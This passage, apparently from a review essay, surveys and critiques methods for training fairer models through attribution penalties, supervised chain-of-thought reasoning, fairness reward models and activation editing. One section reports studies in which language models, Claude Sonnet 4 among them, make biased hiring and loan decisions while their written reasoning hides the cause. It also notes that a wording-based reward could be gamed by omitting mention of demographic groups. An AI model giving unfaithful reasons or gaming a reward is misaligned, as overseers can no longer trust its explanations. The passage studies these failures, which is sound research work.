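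dₖ = [cₖ(men) − cₖ(women)]²

For example, if removing a parameter raises the loss by 0.1 for men and 0.3 for women, the two values of cₖ are 0.01 and 0.09, and the parity score is 0.0064. The network's score is the sum of the scores of all its parameters.

Computing this exactly would mean removing every parameter in turn at each training step, which is impractical. Li and colleagues instead estimate the effect of removing a parameter from the gradient of the group's loss with respect to it, gₖ:

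cₖ(group) ≈ (gₖ × wₖ)²

This is gradient × input applied to parameters, and it is just as approximate. With a gradient of 0.2 and a parameter of 0.5, the estimated change in the loss is 0.1.

For each layer, the method lists these estimates for both groups and computes the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 when their values are in the same proportions. The full loss is:

loss = task loss + λ × fairness penalty − β × Σ cosine similarity of each layer

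Li and colleagues based the method on an experiment with Adult, a set of US census records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They trained a three-layer network with an ordinary fairness penalty and no alignment term, and gradually increased the penalty's weight.

| Weight of the fairness penalty, λ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity gap | 0.160 | 0.084 | 0.048 | 0.022 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
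| Parity score | 0.624 | 0.391 | 0.101 | 0.070 | 0.046 | 0.039 |
| Similarity, summed over layers (maximum 3) | 0.67 | 1.38 | 1.53 | 1.63 | 1.63 | 1.80 |

As the gap between men and women shrank, the network's parameters became more equally important for both. Li and colleagues conclude that misalignment is "a fundamental reason for unfairness". But the fairness penalty could have caused both changes. The last column also shows that a network can come within one percentage point of demographic parity while its similarity is far below the maximum.

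Adding the alignment term improved on the fairness penalty alone in most tests. Li and colleagues compared methods at similar average precision, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. On Adult, at an average precision of about 0.770, FAIRER's demographic parity gap was 41.6% smaller than that of the next best method, which trains on blends of examples from the two groups.

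FAIRER also did best at recognising wavy hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. When the task was to predict whether people would find a face attractive, its gain over the fairness penalty alone was smaller. With the lightest penalty, the gap was 0.320 for FAIRER and 0.331 for the fairness penalty alone, at almost the same precision.

On Credit, which had only 500 training examples, the blending method had a smaller demographic parity gap than FAIRER. Combining the two reduced FAIRER's gap slightly, from 0.0169 to 0.0155.

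The fairness penalty appears to account for most of the reduction in the gap between groups. When Li and colleagues used only the alignment term, the gap on Adult fell from 0.16 to 0.14, while the lightest fairness penalty in the table, without alignment, reduced it to 0.084. Alignment alone raised average precision slightly, from 0.776 to 0.781, so adding it may do little or no harm to accuracy. It makes training slower, because it requires the gradient of a gradient. Training on CelebA with the demographic parity penalty took 1,398 seconds with alignment and 812 without it.

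### Group Counterfactual Integrated Gradients

In *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) compare input attributions. Their measure, Group Counterfactual Integrated Gradients (GCIG), explains each decision from two baselines, one for each group.

Each baseline is the average input for people who share a group and a label. A lender would have four baselines: men who repaid, women who repaid, men who defaulted and women who defaulted. The method keeps running averages during training because a small batch may contain few people from one of these categories.

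For someone who repaid, the method computes integrated gradients of the logit from the average man who repaid and again from the average woman who repaid. It then divides each set of scores, A₀ and A₁, by its L2 norm, so that only their proportions count, and measures the distance between the results:

disparity = ‖ A₀ / ‖A₀‖ − A₁ / ‖A₁‖ ‖

The explanation penalty averages this disparity separately for each label and adds the averages. The full training method, FAIRX, also includes a fairness penalty:

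loss = cross-entropy + λ₁ × explanation penalty + λ₂ × equalized odds penalty

To illustrate what the disparity measures, suppose a model's logit is 0.1 × income (in thousands of dollars) + 0.5 × years in the current job − 8. An applicant earns $60,000, has been in their current job for eight years and later repays the loan.

| Baseline | Average income | Average years | Attributions (income, years) | Normalised |
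|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men who repaid | 50 | 4 | (1.0, 2.0) | (0.45, 0.89) |
| Women who repaid | 40 | 7 | (2.0, 0.5) | (0.97, 0.24) |

The disparity is 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 2, even though the model applies one formula to everybody and doesn't receive the applicant's gender. The explanations differ only because the two averages differ. Before normalisation, the difference is each weight multiplied by the gap between the averages, so it is the same for every applicant. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) derive this result for linear models in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*.

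The penalty therefore discourages a model from using inputs whose averages differ between groups, even when people have the same label. This could reduce the model's reliance on proxies, but it could also discourage the use of legitimate inputs such as income.

Normalisation also creates a loophole. The lender that considers only the applicant's district has a single input, so normalising turns every attribution into 1 or −1. That input is 1 for people inside the district and 0 for people outside it, and both groups' averages lie in between, so everyone is either above both averages or below both. The two explanations therefore always agree, and the disparity is zero.

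### What FAIRX changed

Popoola and Sheppard tested FAIRX on Adult, COMPAS, German Credit (1,000 loan applicants) and Bank Marketing (whether a customer opens a deposit account). They compared it with ordinary training and five fairness methods. One alters the inputs, one sets separate decision thresholds for each group, two impose equalized odds during training, and one trains the model against a second network that learns to infer the sensitive attribute. The equalized odds gap in the table is the difference in true positive rates plus the difference in false positive rates.

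| Dataset | Measure | Ordinary training | Best of the six baselines | FAIRX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | Disparity | 0.190 | 0.152 | 0.066 |
| | Equalized odds gap | 0.333 | 0.160 | 0.120 |
| | F1 | 0.830 | 0.831 | 0.833 |
| COMPAS | Disparity | 0.193 | 0.147 | 0.034 |
| | Equalized odds gap | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| | F1 | 0.967 | 0.967 | 0.967 |
| Adult | Disparity | 0.191 | 0.190 | 0.054 |
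| | Equalized odds gap | 0.142 | 0.061 | 0.141 |
| | F1 | 0.669 | 0.680 | 0.676 |
| Bank Marketing | Disparity | 0.169 | 0.116 | 0.057 |
| | Equalized odds gap | 0.076 | 0.050 | 0.062 |
| | F1 | 0.538 | 0.548 | 0.534 |

FAIRX reduced disparity by 65% to 82% compared with ordinary training, with little effect on F1. But it was the only method that trained on this measure, and Popoola and Sheppard did not check the result with a different attribution method.

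The effect on outcomes is less clear. On Adult, disparity fell by 72% but the equalized odds gap barely changed. The gap fell on German Credit and Bank Marketing, but FAIRX includes an equalized odds penalty, which alone could explain the improvement.

F1 is also a poor measure of accuracy on German Credit, where 700 of the 1,000 applicants are good risks. A model that approved everyone would have an F1 of about 0.824 and an equalized odds gap of zero. All seven methods had F1 scores between 0.819 and 0.833, so some of FAIRX's smaller gap could come from approving nearly everyone.

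The COMPAS results raise more serious doubts. An F1 of 0.967 means that at least 93% of the people predicted to reoffend did so. Li and colleagues' ordinary networks had an average precision of about 0.65 on COMPAS, and the difference between the two measures probably does not explain such a large gap. The model may have had an input that revealed the outcome, such as a column that officials filled in after a person had reoffended. This would also explain why five of the seven methods had the same F1 and equalized odds gap to three decimal places, because the fairness terms would have had almost no room to change the predictions.

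COMPAS is also the only dataset on which Popoola and Sheppard tested the parts of the FAIRX loss separately.

| Training on COMPAS | F1 | Equalized odds gap | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss only | 0.974 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| With equalized odds penalty | 0.974 | 0.017 | 0.034 |
| With explanation penalty | 0.974 | 0.017 | 0.028 |
| With both | 0.974 | 0.017 | 0.023 |

The explanation penalty alone reduced disparity by only about 6%, and the equalized odds gap was the same in every version. The test therefore provides no evidence that matching explanations makes outcomes fairer.

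The two sets of COMPAS figures are also inconsistent. With ordinary training, disparity is 0.193 in the main comparison but 0.030 here, which is lower than FAIRX's 0.034 in the main comparison. Popoola and Sheppard don't explain the difference. Their text normalises attributions by the L2 norm and their pseudocode by the L1 norm, which could change the scale, but they don't indicate that the two tests used different norms. The discrepancy makes it hard to judge how much the explanation penalty contributed to the 82% reduction.

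Popoola and Sheppard also examined whether models with smaller equalized odds gaps had more similar explanations across groups. Across 140 trained models, the gap accounted for only 5.9% of the variation in explanation disparity (R² = 0.059). The correlation was 0.38 on German Credit but −0.02 on Adult. They conclude that equalized odds doesn't capture procedural fairness. The link may also be weak because the disparity largely reflects differences between group averages. In either case, developers who reduce the equalized odds gap or the explanation disparity have little reason to expect the other to fall.

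### Matching real people instead of averages

In *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, Popoola and Sheppard's later method, Counterfactual Explanation Consistency, compares real people instead of group averages. It matches each applicant with the person in the other group who has the same label and the most similar finances. It then computes integrated gradients for both people from one shared baseline and penalises the distance between the normalised scores.

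Popoola and Sheppard's argument for a shared baseline also applies to GCIG. Suppose one applicant earns $60,000 and is in a group that averages $50,000, while another earns $62,000 and is in a group that averages $55,000. Measured from their own groups' averages, their incomes are $10,000 and $7,000 higher, so their attributions differ by more than their incomes do, and in the opposite direction. Measured from a shared baseline of $50,000, their incomes are $10,000 and $12,000 higher, which preserves the real $2,000 difference. Popoola and Sheppard call the distortion from separate baselines a "spurious term". In GCIG, the applicant stays the same and only the baseline changes, so for a linear model the spurious term is the entire difference in attributions before normalisation.

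The table compares ordinary training with the new method, which again includes an equalized odds penalty. The explanation gap ranges from 0 to 1, and the equalized odds gap is now the larger of the difference in true positive rates and the difference in false positive rates.

| Dataset | Explanation gap: ordinary | Explanation gap: matched | Equalized odds gap: ordinary | Equalized odds gap: matched | F1: ordinary | F1: matched |
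|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.559 | 0.208 | 0.210 | 0.018 | 0.826 | 0.815 |
| Adult | 0.478 | 0.083 | 0.124 | 0.062 | 0.678 | 0.656 |
| US mortgages, 2024 | 0.360 | 0.159 | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.989 | 0.968 |

On the mortgage data, explanations again became much more similar without any improvement in outcomes, although the original gap was already tiny. Some of the comparisons with other methods look unreliable. On artificial data, the method that sets separate thresholds to achieve equalized odds had a gap of 0.596, compared with 0.049 for ordinary training. The method is designed to remove this gap, so such a large increase suggests a fault in the implementation.

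Popoola and Sheppard tested the parts of the loss separately on German Credit. The explanation penalty alone reduced the equalized odds gap from 0.2615 to exactly zero, which they take as a sign that consistent reasoning naturally promotes equal outcomes. But the model's F1 was 0.8235, the score for approving everyone when 70% of applicants are good risks. Approving everyone would also produce a gap of exactly zero, so the model more likely did that. Popoola and Sheppard also report that heavy explanation penalties pushed the model towards giving nearly everyone the same prediction.

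Matching real people can expose the lender that uses only the applicant's district. If two financially similar applicants live on opposite sides of the district's boundary, their normalised attributions are 1 and −1, and the explanation gap is at its maximum. Popoola and Sheppard do not match applicants on address, because it can stand in for race. If they matched on district, most matched applicants would live on the same side of the boundary and the gap would be close to zero. The method therefore still depends on someone judging which characteristics are legitimate reasons for a decision.

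## Written reasons in language models

A large language model can write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers, so the reference rationale can be text instead of marked words or pixels. Developers can train a model to reproduce approved reasoning word by word, or let it write its own and reward good results.

Most studies of this kind measure bias with BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social groups. Its "ambiguous" questions leave out the evidence needed to choose a person, and "disambiguated" versions supply it. *Evaluating Social Biases in LLM Reasoning* (Wu, Tao and colleagues, 2025) quotes an ambiguous question in which a Muslim and a Mormon both flee a crime scene shortly before a bomb explodes. The question is who probably planted the bomb, and the correct answer is "Not enough info". One model first wrote that it couldn't tell, but then wrote about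 links between Muslim extremists and bombings and chose the Muslim.

### Approved texts and rewards

To train by imitation, a developer usually has a stronger model write reasoning for many questions and keeps only the texts that end in the correct answer. For the bomb question, an approved text might be "Both people fled, but nothing links either to the bomb, so there is not enough information." Training then raises the probability of each word of that text, given the question and the words before it:

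loss = −Σₜ log P(wₜ | question, w₁ … wₜ₋₁)

This is the cross-entropy loss of ordinary classifiers, added up over the words of the text. It can be split into two parts:

loss = −log P(reasoning | question) − log P(answer | question, reasoning)

The second part conditions on the question as well as the reasoning, and nothing in the loss requires the answer to depend on the reasoning. A model can therefore learn to write the approved reasoning and still base its answer on the question alone.

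To train with rewards, the developer has the model write several responses to the same question and scores each one. Suppose two of five responses to the bomb question end in "Not enough info" and get a reward of 1, while the others get 0. The average is 0.4, so the two correct responses are 0.6 above it and the others 0.4 below. Training makes the words of the responses above the average more likely and the words of those below it less likely. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a stereotyped argument that happens to end correctly also gets a reward of 1. To supervise the reasons, the developer needs a reward that depends on the reasoning.

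### What imitation changes

In *Reasoning Towards Fairness*, Kabra, Jha and Reddy (2025) compared training on reasoning with training on answers alone. They used SQuAD-v2, a set of reading comprehension questions with no fairness labels, and had a 32-billion-parameter model write the reasoning. They then trained three smaller models and tested them on BBQ questions about age, religion and nationality. The table shows percent accuracy averaged over those three topics.

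| Training | LLaMA 3.1 8B: ambiguous | LLaMA 3.1 8B: disambiguated | Mistral 7B: ambiguous | Mistral 7B: disambiguated | Phi-4: ambiguous | Phi-4: disambiguated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 14.5 | 71.0 | 8.8 | 81.8 | 13.9 | 70.4 |
| Answers only | 70.9 | 64.7 | 69.3 | 65.3 | 67.2 | 61.9 |
| Reasoning and answers | 82.8 | 93.4 | 84.7 | 88.2 | 83.4 | 88.6 |

Training on answers alone produced about four fifths of the improvement on ambiguous questions. SQuAD-v2 includes questions whose answers aren't in its texts, so either kind of training can teach a model to decline to answer. But answer-only training reduced accuracy on disambiguated questions by 6 to 17 points, probably because the models declined too often. Adding the reasoning raised accuracy on both kinds of question, so it may mainly help a model recognise when the evidence is sufficient.

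Kabra and colleagues also trained LLaMA on reasoning that had led to wrong answers, and its overall accuracy fell to between 13% and 16%. They take this as evidence that the quality of the reasoning matters. But the answers in that training set were wrong too, so the test can't separate the effect of bad reasoning from the effect of wrong answers.

A model can easily look unbiased on BBQ by declining to answer. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026) found that admitting a lack of information was the only reasoning behaviour associated with "unknown" answers. In *BiasTrace*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) told Qwen3-14B to rely only on the context and watch for bias. Its error rate on ambiguous questions fell from 1.30% to 0.16%, but on disambiguated questions, where the context gives the answer, it rose from 11.06% to 29.15%, mostly because of unnecessary "unknown" answers.

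Accuracy also doesn't show whether the remaining errors follow stereotypes. Wu and colleagues examined this with models trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. The reasoning version of LLaMA 3.1 8B was more accurate on ambiguous questions than the ordinary version (0.90 versus 0.82). When the models picked a person, the reasoning version chose against the stereotype slightly less often (in 0.51 of cases versus 0.56). Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning improves accuracy without reducing bias.

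Wu and colleagues' figures can be read more favourably for the reasoning model, which gave stereotyped answers to roughly 5% of all ambiguous questions (0.10 × 0.49), compared with roughly 8% for the ordinary model (0.18 × 0.44). They also report that the reasoning model's bias was similar or worse in nine of 11 categories, but higher scores are better under their formula, so it did equally well or better in those nine.

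### Preferences, rewards and revision

Developers can also train on pairs of texts, one approved and one stereotyped. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Debias*, first fine-tuned a model to write unbiased reasoning and to correct biased reasoning. They then compared two continuations from the point where the stereotype enters, which leaves the sound steps before it alone. The training signal for each pair is:

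margin = β log (P₊ / P₊ before) − β log (P₋ / P₋ before)

P₊ is the probability of the approved continuation, P₋ is that of the stereotyped one, and "before" refers to a fixed reference copy of the model. If training doubles P₊ and halves P₋, the margin is 1.39β. The loss falls as the margin grows, and an extra term keeps the model from improving only on easy pairs.

The final version of Self-Debias scored 97.0% on BBQ, and the comparison model, Qwen3-8B, scored 95.2%. Self-Debias also scored higher on a fairness test based on credit decisions (65.8% against 52.2%), but the two scored almost the same on one based on toxic comments (72.1% against 72.4%). Most of the gains came from the initial fine-tuning, after which the model scored 96.8% on BBQ and 64.2% on the credit test. The score on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, also rose from 83.7% to 93.1%, so some of the improvement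 may come from answering questions better in general.

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FairReason*, compared training by imitation with training by rewards on Qwen3-8B. They mixed questions about bias with general reasoning problems in varying proportions. The table gives accuracy on BBQ and on MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

| Share of bias questions in training | BBQ: imitation | BBQ: rewards | MATH-500: imitation | MATH-500: rewards |
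|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.79 | 0.82 | 69.5 | 71.0 |
| 20% | 0.85 | 0.87 | 60.7 | 61.5 |
| 100% | 0.86 | 0.88 | 51.5 | 52.0 |

Pan and colleagues recommend training with rewards on a mix containing about 20% bias questions. Rewards gave higher BBQ scores than imitation at every proportion, but they also started higher, and adding bias questions raised scores by about as much under imitation (0.07) as under rewards (0.06). Mathematics scores fell by 18 or 19 points under both methods as bias questions replaced reasoning problems, perhaps partly because the models had less practice at reasoning. Pan and colleagues also trained on BBQ questions, so their gains are weaker evidence of general improvement than those of Kabra and colleagues, who did not.

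Training can also reduce bias much less than having the model revise its answer. Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Debias It Yourself*, wrote training examples based on five techniques that psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people. In one of these, individuation, the model attends to the person instead of the group, gathers specific details, and adjusts its judgement. Across three models and five bias tests, training on 500 such examples reduced bias only modestly and inconsistently. Having a model revise its first answer using the same steps worked much better, with or without the training.

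Feng and colleagues found nearly the opposite for revision. When they asked ordinary models to correct themselves, average scores across eight tests fell by 6.5 to 13.5 points. The difference may be due to the instructions, since Raj and colleagues gave the model a specific procedure to follow.

### A reward that reads the reasoning

In *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025) built a reward for the fairness of the reasons themselves. They trained a small language model on 255,000 reasoning steps that another model had labelled as biased or unbiased. The trained model gives each step a fairness score between 0 and 1, and the response's score is the average over its steps.

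Hall and colleagues didn't use this reward to retrain a model. Instead, they had a model answer each question 32 times and gave the fairer responses more weight in a vote:

weight of a response ∝ exp(score / τ)

In one example, the model had to predict whether a defendant would reoffend. One response treated race as neutral, predicted low risk, and scored 0.931. Another cited higher reoffending rates among Black people, predicted high risk, and scored 0.699. With τ = 0.2, the fairer response counts 3.2 times as much in the vote.

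Reweighting each response according to its stated reasons made outcomes more equal without changing the model itself. The gap in false positive rates between Black and white defendants fell by 25% to 75%, disparities in comment moderation shrank by up to 40%, and the gender gap in predicting occupations from biographies narrowed by more than 20%. Accuracy did not fall significantly in the main tests.

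The scores depend heavily on wording. A response that mentioned a racial statistic but based its decision on other facts scored 0.7443, nearly the same as one that used race in its final assessment (0.7450). Hall and colleagues suspect that the labels are responsible, because the labelling model tended to flag any mention of a demographic correlation. If a developer used this score as a training reward, a model could raise it by not mentioning demographic groups, even if they still affected its decisions.

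### Decisions that the reasoning does not explain

The main objection to supervising written reasons is that they may not have produced the answer. Hall and colleagues cite Turpin and colleagues (2023) for the finding that language models' explanations are often unfaithful. Researchers can test faithfulness directly in hiring decisions by changing the candidate's race or gender and leaving the rest of the résumé the same.

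In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested instructions not to discriminate on several commercial and open models. In simple tests, the instructions almost eliminated bias. When they added realistic details, such as a description of the company or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points. The differences consistently favoured Black over white candidates and women over men.

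Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasons for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, and neither method found any mention of race or gender. They also examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which had been trained to reason, in a setting where it favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points. For 63 résumés, its decision flipped when only the demographic signal changed, yet its reasoning never mentioned that signal.

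Neither form of supervision would necessarily catch these cases. A text that discusses only skills and experience could pass as approved reasoning, and a reward for unbiased wording would penalise little in it. The bias becomes visible only when someone compares the decisions on two versions of the same résumé.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated that comparison for seven models that made decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. They counted a bias as unstated if a characteristic significantly changed decisions but the model cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped. In hiring, these unstated effects were usually 3 to 5 percentage points. Most models had unstated biases in favour of women and minorities.

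Claude Sonnet 4 evaluated two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Its written reason for rejecting one was that the applicant's debt was too high relative to income. It approved the other after describing the same debt as outweighed by creditworthiness. Training a model to reason doesn't seem to solve the problem, since the reasoning model QwQ-32B had as many unstated biases in loan decisions as a comparable model without that training.

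A chain of thought can influence a model's answer even when it omits some of the causes of that answer. When Feng and colleagues forced models to begin their reasoning with a stereotyped step, accuracy fell by as much as 11.6 points on one test. The models then wrote words such as "Wait" or "But" in 12% to 33% of cases, but usually failed to correct the answer.

Biased answers don't always come with biased wording. Feng and colleagues found stereotyped reasoning in only 29.2% of 89 errors that Qwen3-8B made on ordinary BBQ questions. Ramineni and colleagues labelled about 251,000 pieces of reasoning and found that the strongest predictor of a stereotyped wrong answer was overthinking, where a model repeatedly expresses doubt and returns to the same options. A reward based only on detecting prejudiced statements would miss this pattern.

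### Editing internal representations

Karvonen and Marks propose changing the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it reads, instead of its stated reasons. They ran each model on artificial scenarios that differed in race or gender and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, u, along which the model represents the attribute. (They also adjust for how much each activation varies and scale u to length 1.) While the model reads a résumé, they move every activation, v, to the midpoint between the groups, b:

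v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

For example, if the two groups' averages lie at 1 and 3 along this direction, the midpoint is 2. The edit moves an activation at 2.8 to 2 and leaves everything at right angles to the direction unchanged. It applies to every word in every layer and requires no retraining.

Across four open models, this reduced the gaps in interview rates to below 2.5 percentage points, and usually below 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, a signal Karvonen and Marks had not used to derive the direction. The edit can therefore reduce the effect of a proxy that nobody has marked. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by less than 0.5 points for two models, but by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the other two. The method needs access to a model's internal activations, and Karvonen and Marks tested it only for bias between Black and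 white candidates and between men and women.

### Why attribution penalties do not transfer directly

A developer might instead try to penalise attribution to a candidate's name, as earlier methods did for identity words. Wang and colleagues excluded reasoning models and chain-of-thought prompts from their study because attributions for these predictions fell mainly on the intermediate steps, not on the input. A name can affect what a model writes, which can then determine the decision.

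Suppose a model reads a résumé from "Maria", writes that the candidate lacks leadership experience, and gives rejection a probability of 0.90. Replacing "Maria" with a blank but keeping the written reasoning might lower the probability only to 0.89, so the name's attribution is 0.01. If the blank is there before the model starts writing, the model might reason differently and give rejection a probability of 0.60. The name's full effect is then 0.30, and a penalty on its attribution would miss nearly all of that effect.

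Measuring the full effect requires removing the name and generating new reasoning many times, because the text varies between attempts. Training on the result is also harder. The model chooses each word from a fixed vocabulary, so an ordinary gradient can't pass from the decision back through the written text to the name.

Attributions can still be useful when a model answers directly. In Wang and colleagues' hate speech experiments, attributions were a more reliable way to identify biased predictions than the reasons language models wrote.

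## Where the reference reasons come from and who judges them

An explanation penalty teaches a network whatever reasons the reference rationale contains, good or bad. Developers have taken references from word lists, from people who highlight text, from image segmentation programs and from other models. The source affects how much the reference costs, which distinctions it can capture and whose judgement the network learns.

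### Word lists

Word lists take the least work to produce, because a few dozen entries cover a whole dataset. Kennedy and colleagues needed only 25 group names for all their Gab posts. But each entry applies the same judgement to every sentence containing the word. If "queer" is listed with a target attribution of zero, the target is zero in both "I am queer and happy" and "get lost, queer", even though the word is the insult in the second sentence and a classifier should use it.

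Lists also go out of date as people invent new insults and spellings, so someone has to maintain them. In a table of applicants, the equivalent is a set of forbidden columns. Deciding whether to forbid a column is simple if it records only gender, but harder for one like postcode, which can carry legitimate information and also act as a proxy for race.

### People who mark text

Annotators can judge each sentence separately, highlighting "queer" in the insult but not in the self-description. This costs far more. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, spent about $1,000 on a study with 3,000 short ratings. At that price per rating, three annotations for each of HateXplain's 20,148 posts would cost about $20,000, and highlighting words probably takes longer than choosing a rating.

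A highlight shows which word mattered to the annotator but not why. Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to play different people, classify posts and list the words behind each decision in *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning*. One post joked about white South Africans looking "corporate" in swimming costumes. The model called it hate speech when playing someone with higher education, offensive when playing a left-wing person and normal when playing a right-wing person. It picked out the word "white" in its reasoning each time. A loss that raised attribution on "white" would not distinguish between these three reasons.

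HateXplain also has no highlights for posts labelled normal, so its annotators never showed what makes a harmless post harmless.

The highlights may also be a better guide for some targeted groups than for others. In *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026) measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well attributions matched HateXplain's highlights. For BERT, the match was 0.58 for posts about women and 0.47 for posts about refugees. They then trained RoBERTa to predict the highlights as well as the label. The average match rose from 0.55 to 0.58, but the gap between the best- and worst-matched groups fell only from 0.058 to 0.052. Training the network to hide which group a post targeted reduced the gap more, to 0.036, and combining the two methods brought it to 0.030.

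These gaps are uncertain. BERT's scores for women and refugees differ by 0.11, yet the paper gives its largest gap as 0.08. Talukdar and colleagues also note that some posts have inconsistent highlights, so no model could match them perfectly.

Experts can recognise evidence that other annotators miss, but they are scarcer and more expensive. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024) notes that legal scholars might mark texts about forced labour differently from the annotators whose highlights it used. Expertise is most useful when the dispute is about facts. A dermatologist, for example, knows that a coloured patch next to a lesion has nothing to do with cancer. But whether a lender should consider someone's postcode is partly a moral question, and experience in lending doesn't settle it.

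### Whose reasons the reference records

Developers usually merge several people's highlights into one reference, which treats disagreement as error. In *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023) examined whether this disagreement is related to demographics. They recruited six groups of annotators, one for each combination of two age ranges (under 36 and over 37) and three ethnicities (Black, Latino and white). Each annotator answered about ten items from one of three datasets and highlighted the words that supported each answer. Pay averaged £7.10 an hour.

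| Dataset | Task | Items | Annotators | Items where all six groups gave the same answer | Average share of words highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynaSent | Is a customer review positive or negative? | 480 | 288 | 209 | 31.9% |
| SST-2 | Is a sentence from a film review positive or negative? | 263 | 156 | 152 | 29.6% |
| CoS-E | Common-sense questions | 500 | 300 | 161 | 33.0% |

Jakobsen and colleagues compared highlights only where all six groups had given the same answer, and the groups still highlighted different words. In one CoS-E question, about where people stand in a line outside, annotators could agree on "bus depot" because of "people standing", "a line outside" or both. White annotators' highlights were on average the most similar to those of other groups, while young Black annotators' highlights were the least similar, especially in the two review datasets.

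*Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) also found that people who chose identical labels could explain them differently, though it covered only a few annotators.

Jakobsen and colleagues then trained 16 transformer models on each dataset and scored the words with two attribution methods. One combines attention weights across layers, and the other, layer-wise relevance propagation, passes the output score back through the network to the words. They took each model's highest-scoring words as its reasons and measured their overlap with each group's highlights.

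On the two review datasets, relevance propagation matched older annotators better than younger ones of the same ethnicity, except on SST-2, where it matched young white annotators better than older white ones. Attention showed similar patterns but varied more between models. On CoS-E, the groups barely differed.

With relevance propagation, the average overlap (token F1) was 0.29, and the gap between a model's best- and worst-matched groups averaged 0.054, nearly a fifth of the average overlap. Measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed this gap, because a model that predicted a group's answers well did not necessarily match the group's reasons. Larger models were generally more accurate, but their attributions matched people's highlights less in most tests, and the gaps between groups were no smaller. Of four distilled models (small models trained to imitate larger ones), only one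 had smaller gaps than average on both measures of overlap.

Jakobsen and colleagues suggest that the training texts may favour the language of certain age groups. Another possible reason is that white annotators' highlights were closer to everyone else's. A model that relied on the most widely recognised evidence would then match white annotators best, even if nothing in its training favoured them.

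Jakobsen and colleagues had only one annotator per group for each item, so they couldn't check whether two people from different groups disagree more than two people from the same group. The groups were also less distinct than their labels suggest. The researchers excluded 185 of the initial 929 participants, many because their reported ethnicity didn't match the recruitment platform's records. Many of these were registered as Latino but described themselves as white.

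Yang and colleagues partly replicated the finding with three newer language models: GPT-OSS-120B, Mistral-Medium and Qwen3-32B. They reused the human annotations for SST-2 and CoS-E and asked the models to list the words behind their answers. The lists again matched older white annotators best, this time on CoS-E too. These results extend the finding to new models but not to new annotators. The words a model lists may also differ from those that drove its answer.

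As a cheap substitute for recruiting diverse annotators, they also had the model play a member of each group. This did not significantly improve the match with the real group's highlights on either dataset, and with Qwen3-32B it sometimes made the match significantly worse.

Groups differ in more than what they highlight. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) modelled the rules people seem to follow when they judge whether an AI model's answer is safe. Demographic groups differed, for example, on whether a model should refuse, gently redirect the user or give practical advice when the stakes are high. The rules specific to one group applied mostly to answers the groups rated differently, although some were only alternative explanations for ratings the groups shared.

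The main danger for an explanation penalty is how developers merge the annotators' highlights. HateXplain has three annotators per post, and Eilertsen and colleagues counted a word if at least half of those who highlighted anything chose it. If all three highlight something but only one recognises a phrase as a coded insult, that phrase gets a reference value of 0. Training then lowers the model's attention to the phrase, even though that annotator may have been right.

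### Image segmentation

A segmentation program can automatically outline the objects in photographs at almost no cost per picture. The outlines show where objects are but not which ones matter for a particular decision. In an example from Hong and colleagues, Segment Anything (SAM), a widely used program, mainly outlined the surroundings in a picture of dogs.

A preliminary test compared SAM's masks with those that ALIGN's masker had learned. The area inside each mask was kept sharp, the rest was blurred, and the pictures were given to already trained classifiers. If a mask covers the right area, accuracy should hardly change. The table shows an ordinary classifier's accuracy in percent on two collections of photographs.

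| Collection | Original pictures | Blurred outside SAM's mask | Blurred outside ALIGN's learned mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC2007 | 85.4 | 80.0 | 85.9 |
| LabelMe | 80.8 | 75.1 | 81.1 |

SAM's masks therefore left out useful evidence in some pictures. On a third collection, Caltech101, the choice of mask made almost no difference. The comparison favours the learned masks, because Hong and colleagues had trained them to preserve a classifier's correct predictions. Four volunteers who compared the two kinds of mask favoured the learned ones less clearly, choosing them 149 times and SAM's 115 times.

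Poor masks can also do harm when used as the reference during training. Hong and colleagues included a control that used each pixel's brightness as its reference value.

| Reference used in training | VOC2007 | LabelMe | Caltech101 | SUN09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 80.3 | 99.95 | 81.8 |
| SAM | 85.5 | 77.7 | 99.80 | 79.7 |
| Pixel brightness | 86.9 | 78.8 | 99.86 | 80.1 |
| Learned masks | 86.9 | 80.2 | 99.98 | 82.5 |

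Hong and colleagues write that both fixed references improved performance, but in these figures accuracy was higher with a reference than without one in only one of the eight comparisons, which used pixel brightness on VOC2007. Brightness also gave higher accuracy than SAM on all four collections, even though it has nothing to do with what a picture shows. A small gain in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a reference contains good reasons.

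### References made by other models

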